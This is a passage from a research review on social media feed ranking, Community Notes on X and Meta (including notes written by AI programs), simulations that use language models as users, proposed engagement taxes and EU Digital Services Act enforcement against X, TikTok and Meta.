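One plausible explanation is that people give up because X doesn't show their notes. An earlier version of the research supported this, and Laprevotte cites it as showing that contributors whose first note appears are far more likely to write again. The updated version uses a better method, the same comparison around the 0.40 threshold that Chuai's team used for deletions. It found that having a first note published raised the chance of writing a second by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%, but the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5, so the true effect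 could be large or zero. When a fault in May 2025 briefly hid all notes on X, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, so many people kept contributing even though nobody could see the results.

Grok, a chatbot that X users can ask to check a post, may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study that found activity there fell after X introduced Grok.

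### Publishing notes by precedent

Since so many notes are waiting for ratings, X could show more of them by requiring less evidence. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every test except the helpfulness threshold, and estimates that about a third would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. But 69% of the older notes in that group received no ratings from established raters after the third day.

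Laprevotte proposes comparing each new note with notes that X has already shown. Suppose X showed a note that had six supporters on one side, five on the other and two opponents. It would be odd to hide a new note with eight supporters on the first side, five on the other and one opponent, because it is at least as strong on every count. The actual rule uses eight measures, including the strength of support and opposition on each side. To qualify, a note must have a minimum amount of support and do at least as well on all eight measures as five earlier notes that X showed. It fails if a note that raters rejected did at least as well as it on all eight. It must also still qualify after one more strongly negative rating is added.

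He ran this rule on the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. To compare quality, he used ratings from people X had shown notes to at random. These people are less likely than other raters to have a prior interest in the subject.

| Notes | Number | Helpful ratings from randomly chosen raters |
|---|---|---|
| X showed them and the rule would too | 69,074 | 92.0% |
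| Only X showed them | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Only the rule would show them | 35,945 | 85.8% |

If X used the rule alongside its current system, it would show 39% more notes. The additional notes would be slightly worse than X's average of 90.8%, but about as good as the notes that X shows and the rule would reject. For notes that both would show, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, which makes little difference when half of all notes take 15 hours or more to appear.

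The rule would also be less reliable. About a third of the notes it would show early no longer qualified once all their ratings were in, so X would have to keep checking them and take some down. Dishonest raters would find it harder to suppress a good note but easier to promote a bad one. In Laprevotte's tests, the share of notes that one established account could suppress fell from 24.4% to 5.6%, while the share that five accounts could promote rose from 4.0% to 17.7%. He suggests a further safeguard that would narrow the gap but show fewer notes. X has not tested the rule or the safeguard on its users, so nobody knows how a note's ratings would change once it was public.

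### Notes written by AI

In 2025 X began to let developers enrol AI programs that find posts and write notes on them. Human volunteers rate these notes like any others. Purnell (2026) analysed the programs' first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026, in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, and their share of new notes reached 12.7% by March.

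| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that X showed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes that X showed, among those with a decision | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Political notes that X showed | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Median time from writing to a decision | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings received per note shown | 304 | 908 |

Part of the AI programs' advantage comes from how X set up the system. Human volunteers, unlike AI programs, can also write notes arguing that a post needs no correction, and these made up 17.6% of human notes. Even if X had shown none of those notes, it would have shown at most 10.9% of the remaining human notes, still well below the AI programs' 18%. The developers may also have chosen posts that are easier to correct.

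Raters' reasons for rejecting notes suggest that AI programs write more neutrally than people do, which is a large advantage in a system that depends on winning over both sides. Only 21% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes called the note argumentative or biased, compared with 33% for human notes. Raters were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect (32% for both), but more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (51% against 42%). For example, an AI program can write a well-sourced correction to a joke that nobody believed.

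AI writers could shorten the delay more than Purnell's figures suggest. He measured the time from when a note was written to when it got a decision, which was about the same for AI and human notes. The longer wait is for someone to write a note, and a program could do that within minutes of a post going up. But each note still needs human raters, and 71.5% of the AI notes were waiting for more ratings when the study ended. More AI notes would lengthen that queue unless X also found more raters or required fewer ratings per note.

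AI writing of notes has grown since Purnell's study. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that a handful of AI writers now produce most of the notes that X shows, and that the number of published notes from human authors is far below its peak. According to Purnell, X has not said who runs the AI accounts or which models they use. If several of them rely on the same model, they could all miss the same false claim or repeat the same mistake. Human raters would catch some of these errors, but they would have to notice them in notes that are neutral in tone and full of links.

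The AI programs also depend on professional reporting. Purnell found that the sources they cited most often included Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes. With fewer professional fact-checkers, both the programs and the volunteers would have less to cite.

### Meta's version

Meta has ended its partnerships with outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopted a version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's published algorithm. TikTok and YouTube have tested similar features. Meta's version opened in March 2025, and by July about 70,000 contributors had written some 15,000 notes, according to Truong and colleagues. Meta said it had published about 6% of them, which would be around 900 notes in four months on platforms with billions of users.

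Chuai and colleagues collected figures that help show what Meta gave up. Meta claimed that labelling false posts and ranking them lower reduced later sharing by about 80%, compared with 61% for notes on X. Labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%, compared with 15% for notes. The comparison is loose because Meta's figures are its own and the numbers cover different posts and years. They suggest that a note is at least as effective as a fact-checker's label, and that much of the old system's effect came from ranking false posts lower.

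In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, assessed the plan to extend notes to other countries. According to Laprevotte, the board's report concluded that the current system is too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand this way. Outsiders can't check this as they can for X, because neither Meta nor TikTok has released its data or its version of the algorithm.

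## Would a whole platform behave as the experiments suggest, and would it adopt the changes?

X runs Community Notes for all its users, but researchers have tested most alternative rankings on only a few thousand volunteers. If a platform gave one of those rankings to everyone, the posts available for ranking would change too, and the effects might be larger, smaller or of a different kind than in the experiments. The company would also need a reason to adopt the ranking.

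### What a few thousand altered feeds leave out

Participants in a feed experiment keep the same friends, whose feeds don't change. If a new ranking makes the participants less hostile, they may share fewer hostile posts, but hardly anyone who reads their posts is in the experiment. If the whole platform used the new ranking, their friends' feeds would change too, and those friends might share fewer insults in return.

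Suppose a new ranking directly narrows each user's gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 points, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Suppose also that each point of narrowing among a user's friends narrows the user's own gap by another 0.3 points, an invented figure. The total effect is then 1.5 + 0.45 + 0.135 + … = 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.1 points. If the friends' influence were 0.8, also invented, the total would be 7.5 points. An experiment on scattered volunteers would measure about 1.5 points in both cases, because few of their friends would see the new ranking.

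The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge expect a real launch to have a larger effect than their experiment did, partly for this reason. They add in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that journalists and politicians might change what they write to do well under the new ranking.

Users could also adapt in ways that work against the designers' aims. The software behind Uprank Bridging gives higher scores to posts that express personal experience and compassion, so a campaign could learn to attack an opponent through a touching story about a voter. In the experiment, the software scored posts that people had written for a different ranking, but a year after a launch it would be scoring posts written to score well.

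### What ranking teaches the people who post

In November 2026, Clementson argued in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on feeds has concentrated on how a ranked feed changes the person reading it, which is what the 2020 Facebook experiment and the 2023 X experiment tested. But ranking also rewards some messages over others, so people who post learn what will spread, and this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Clementson thinks this explains how the whole information system can face serious risks even though findings about short-term persuasion are mixed.

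Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of political posts are angry and that ranking gives an angry post 20% more reach than a calm one. Each month, writers adjust so that their new posts match the mix that reached people the month before. The odds that a post is angry then grow by a fifth every month:

**odds after t months = starting odds × 1.2ᵗ**

The odds that a new post is angry start at 10 to 90, or 0.11, and reach 0.69 after ten months, when 41% of new posts are angry. A researcher who then gave some users a chronological feed would find 41% angry posts in it and 45% in the ranked feed, and might conclude that ranking matters little. If the platform had never ranked posts, 10% would still be angry.

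Real writers won't respond so neatly, but some evidence suggests that they do respond. In *From Likes to Trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review research on how users quickly learn from likes that attention-grabbing posts win approval even when they are inaccurate. With repetition, sharing such posts can become a habit. In Globig's experiments, people shared more accurately when they expected "trust" reactions instead of likes. Munger thinks audience feedback's influence on content producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media, though he bases this on his own supply-and-demand model, not a measurement.

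Feeds may also distort people's sense of what others approve of. Northwestern University (2026) describes how William Brady's team studied Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, during the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Engagement-based ranking amplified moral outrage and political content, and made users worse at judging social norms. People who overestimate how much outrage others welcome may well post more of it.

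This evidence is stronger on individual habits than on the total supply of false claims, because none of it measures how many extra false claims a platform carries as a result of its ranking. A new ranking also would not remove the whole incentive to post them, since writers can learn from any likes they can see, and links to poor news sources drew relatively more engagement even in Mastodon's chronological feed.

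### A platform of simulated users

Since outsiders can't redesign a whole platform, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated one, with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, making the users' decisions. Each run had 500 users, with profiles based on the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each user's feed held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted ones from strangers.

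The simulated users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this as the share of follows that crossed between groups minus the share that stayed within one. This index averaged −0.84, so about 8% of follows crossed between groups. The most-followed tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and the most-reposted tenth of posts got 90% of all reposts. Strongly partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts than others, with correlations of about 0.1.

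The researchers then tried six changes, all more drastic than a company would likely make. The table shows the largest following any user gained, averaged over five runs, as one measure of how concentrated attention was.

| Design | What it changed | Largest following | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | – | 203 | – |
| Chronological | Showed strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Attention much more equal, but extreme users gained relatively more influence |
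| Downplay dominant | Favoured posts with few reposts | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Boost out-partisan | Favoured posts from the other side | 188 | Little change |
| Bridging attributes | Favoured posts that showed empathy and reasoning | 168 | Extreme users had less advantage and more follows crossed party lines, but overall attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide social statistics | Hid repost and follower counts | 190 | More following and reposting, with the same divisions |
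| Hide biography | Hid profiles from users deciding whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

The bridging design reduced sorting by party the most, but it raised the share of follows between groups only from about 8% to 13%. The chronological feed did not reduce sorting. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when no algorithm filters the rest.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that these problems persist because of the way networks grow. Users repost what provokes them or suits their politics, and reposts introduce their followers to new accounts. Some of those followers then follow them, so partisan reactions determine which accounts become visible later. This resembles the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues proposed for X. If Larooij and Törnberg are right, a new ranking formula would leave most of this process in place.

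However, they overstate their case in saying that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms. Half of each feed on the basic platform consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. In the chronological version, which is a fairer test, sorting by party persisted, as they claim, but the largest following fell by almost three-quarters, so the ranking had caused much of the inequality. The simulation also provides little evidence about Clementson's argument, because its users wrote from fixed profiles in response to the news and had no career or income that depended on reaching an audience.

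### Can a language model stand in for users?

Larooij and Törnberg treat the effects of their six changes as upper limits on what real platforms could achieve. This is right only if the simulated users react as people would. If a language model playing a Republican followed every Republican it encountered, the simulation would make sorting by party look harder to prevent than it is.

This is difficult to check, as the two researchers acknowledge. In 15 of the 35 papers covered by their review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), the only check was whether somebody found the simulation believable. At worst, researchers asked a language model to judge its own believability. Even the more rigorous papers often compared the style of simulated posts with that of real ones, which is a poor test of whether simulated users would respond to a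 new feed as real users would. Sceptics want robustness audits before anyone draws scientific conclusions from such simulations, as in the later position paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026).

Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, and saw the same broad patterns. The patterns are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one model, but language models learn from much of the same text and may share the same stereotypes.

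A better check is to simulate an experiment that researchers have already run on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13,835 simulated users of X, who each saw 20 feeds of 40 posts. Adding two posts from reliable news outlets to each feed raised news's share of the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows from 1.1% to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12%. The effect matched an earlier study of real people in direction and, after adjusting for how much news each study had added, in size.

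The most striking result had no such check. When Li and colleagues moved the two added posts to the top of the feed, news made up 40.8% of simulated users' actions. But the language model received all forty posts at once, whereas a person scrolls and gets bored, so its preference for the top of the list may have a different cause from a person's. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

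A simulation's results also depend on what its builders measure. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg and his coauthors found that a feed of posts liked by people with opposing views led to less toxic conversation across party lines. This finding doesn't contradict the later simulation, which measured who followed and reposted whom.

### Engagement, misinformation and a tax

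A design that worked on a whole platform would still need a company willing to use it. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) use an economic model to show why a company might refuse. The model contains essentially the same feedback loop that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested on readers, and η again stands for the extra points an article gets when a reader likes or shares it.

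Germano and colleagues add a truth for the articles to get right or wrong. They treat it as a point on a line, such as the real effect of a policy, with articles and readers' opinions scattered around it in a bell curve. The further an article lies from the truth, the more misinformation it carries. Readers like or share only articles close to their own view, and readers with extreme views are more likely to react at all. In the simplest version,

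**chance that a reader is the kind who reacts = 1 − e^(−z²/2)**

where z is the reader's distance from the centre in standard deviations. The chance is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. Most likes and shares therefore come from people some way from the truth, for articles that are also some way from it.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A platform ranks two articles, one accurate and one exaggerated, for 200 readers. Whichever article is at the top gets 110 clicks, and the other gets 90. One in ten readers of the accurate article likes or shares it, compared with four in ten readers of the exaggerated one. Suppose the accurate article starts at the top. If only clicks count (η = 0), it leads by 110 points to 90 and stays there. If each like or share counts as ten clicks (η = 10), the accurate article earns 110 + 10 × 11 = 220 points and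 the exaggerated one earns 90 + 10 × 36 = 450, so the exaggerated article moves to the top.

The table shows what the platform earns from each order if every click, like and share brings in one cent.

| Article at the top | Clicks on the exaggerated article | Likes and shares | Income, no tax | Income, tax of 1.2 cents per like or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90 | 47 | 247 cents | **190.6 cents** |
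| Exaggerated | 110 | 53 | **253 cents** | 189.4 cents |

Without a tax, the platform earns more with the exaggerated article on top. Germano and colleagues find this trade-off throughout their model, where a higher η raises engagement, misinformation and polarization, and personalized rankings add more polarization. They propose an "engagement tax" on likes and shares, which would give a profit-maximizing company a reason to choose a lower η. In the two-article example, the order changes only if the tax exceeds the one cent that a like or share is worth.

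A platform could avoid the tax by ranking posts by viewing time instead, as X has begun planning to do, and an enraging video can hold attention without any likes. The model also assumes that opinions centre on the truth, so the majority is roughly right and extreme views are wrong. When most people are mistaken, as they have been about some diseases, some of the readers far from the centre may be closest to the truth, and reducing the influence of their likes and shares would make the ranking less accurate.

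Germano and colleagues also looked for the effect in the real world. In 2018 Facebook introduced its "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which gave more weight to certain kinds of engagement. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who used Facebook or formed their opinions through the internet with people who did not:

**effect = change among the online group after the update − change among the others**

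They found that the update contributed to more extreme views and more affective polarization. Unlike the feed experiments, the update reached everyone at once and gave writers time to adapt. But the two groups may have been moving apart for other reasons. For example, Italy held a bitter general election in March 2018, and people who followed it online may have reacted differently from people who watched it on television. The surveys make a platform-wide effect more plausible but don't establish its size.

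### What companies have done

Platforms may lose little by adopting a better feed. The altered feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had little effect on the average time users spent, and the organisers argue against assuming that platforms have already found the best compromise between profit and social benefit.

Companies can also make large changes quickly, but they have tended not to keep them. Meta dropped its emergency election measures, and Twitter withdrew its quote prompt. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its partnerships with outside fact-checkers in the United States and stop demoting the posts they had rated false. Meta says that a Community Note does not reduce a post's reach, and the end of demotion may matter more than the change in who checks the posts.

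Government pressure can move a company in the other direction. According to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Meta said for years that making its apps much safer and less toxic would break them, then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of nearly all US states. Officials can unite more easily behind protecting children than behind changing how political posts are ranked, so the agreement is weak evidence that similar pressure would change ranking.

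### What the European Union requires

The European Union regulates ranking more directly, through its Digital Services Act. The strictest rules cover platforms that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design and algorithms, including harm to public debate, elections, health and children, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators. They must offer at least one recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using people's personal data to predict what will interest them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

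The Act does not tell platforms to rank for accuracy or common ground. Its most specific rule on feeds requires an option without profiling, which may do little against false claims. A platform could meet this rule with a chronological feed, but such a feed did not make the posts people saw on Facebook more reliable, and most people in Gauthier's X experiment had not been using one. The platform could instead show everyone the same most-liked posts. In Germano's model, that feed is less polarizing than a personalized one but still rewards exaggeration.

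The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). In July 2026 it accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. The Commission began a separate investigation of X's recommender systems in December 2023 and was still expanding it in January 2026, when it published *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation now covers X's move to a ranking model based on Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*.

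The Commission has gone further with TikTok. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks the law. It wants changes that include switching off infinite scrolling, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender system, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. On 6 November it made another preliminary finding, this time against the "For You" feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The more a user watches a certain kind of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends, and the Commission thinks such "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).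 The German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and complains that the company has not yet faced far-reaching consequences (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026).

Meta faces similar charges. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a July finding that both apps are addictive, partly because of their personalized recommendations. More recent steps concern other duties. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes binding promises Meta made in late November about reporting illegal posts and appealing moderation decisions. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a preliminary finding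 on 3 December about scam advertisements.

The findings on ranking concern compulsive use and mental health, even though the Act also names public debate and elections as areas of risk. Part of the reason may be that a company accused of polarizing voters could point to the null results of the 2020 experiments. The Act's rules on data access could eventually help researchers follow whole platforms over time, which would give regulators and companies better evidence.

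### Feeds that users choose

Some developers are building their own feeds instead of waiting for the large companies to change theirs. Bluesky runs on an open protocol, a shared set of technical rules that lets outsiders build feeds for its users to choose from. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that recommends posts about academic papers. People have kept using it, and those who adopt it interact more with posts about research. The feed's developers also see custom feeds as a way to run experiments on real users without a company's permission, as Brady's team did with its own feeds.

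In September 2026 Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced MySky, which lets anyone with a Bluesky account see why a feed contains certain posts and change the feed. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are also building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for creating prosocial feeds on Bluesky and other apps that use the same protocol. Unlike the browser extension, these feeds will work on phones, and people can use them for as long as they like.

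Ovadya's objection to relying on user choice applies here, because users who look for a calmer feed are probably not the ones who share the most abuse. A feed that bridges the opinions of people on Bluesky may also do little to reach conservatives who never joined.

User-chosen feeds would also have to become popular before they changed what people write. In the earlier example, angry posts got 20% more reach than calm ones. Suppose a new feed gives them half as much reach as calm posts, and a share s of all reading moves to it. The average advantage of an angry post disappears when

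**1.2 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s = 1**

which gives s ≈ 0.29. If only 5% of reading moved, angry posts would still get 16.5% more reach than calm ones, and writers would have little reason to change their tone.
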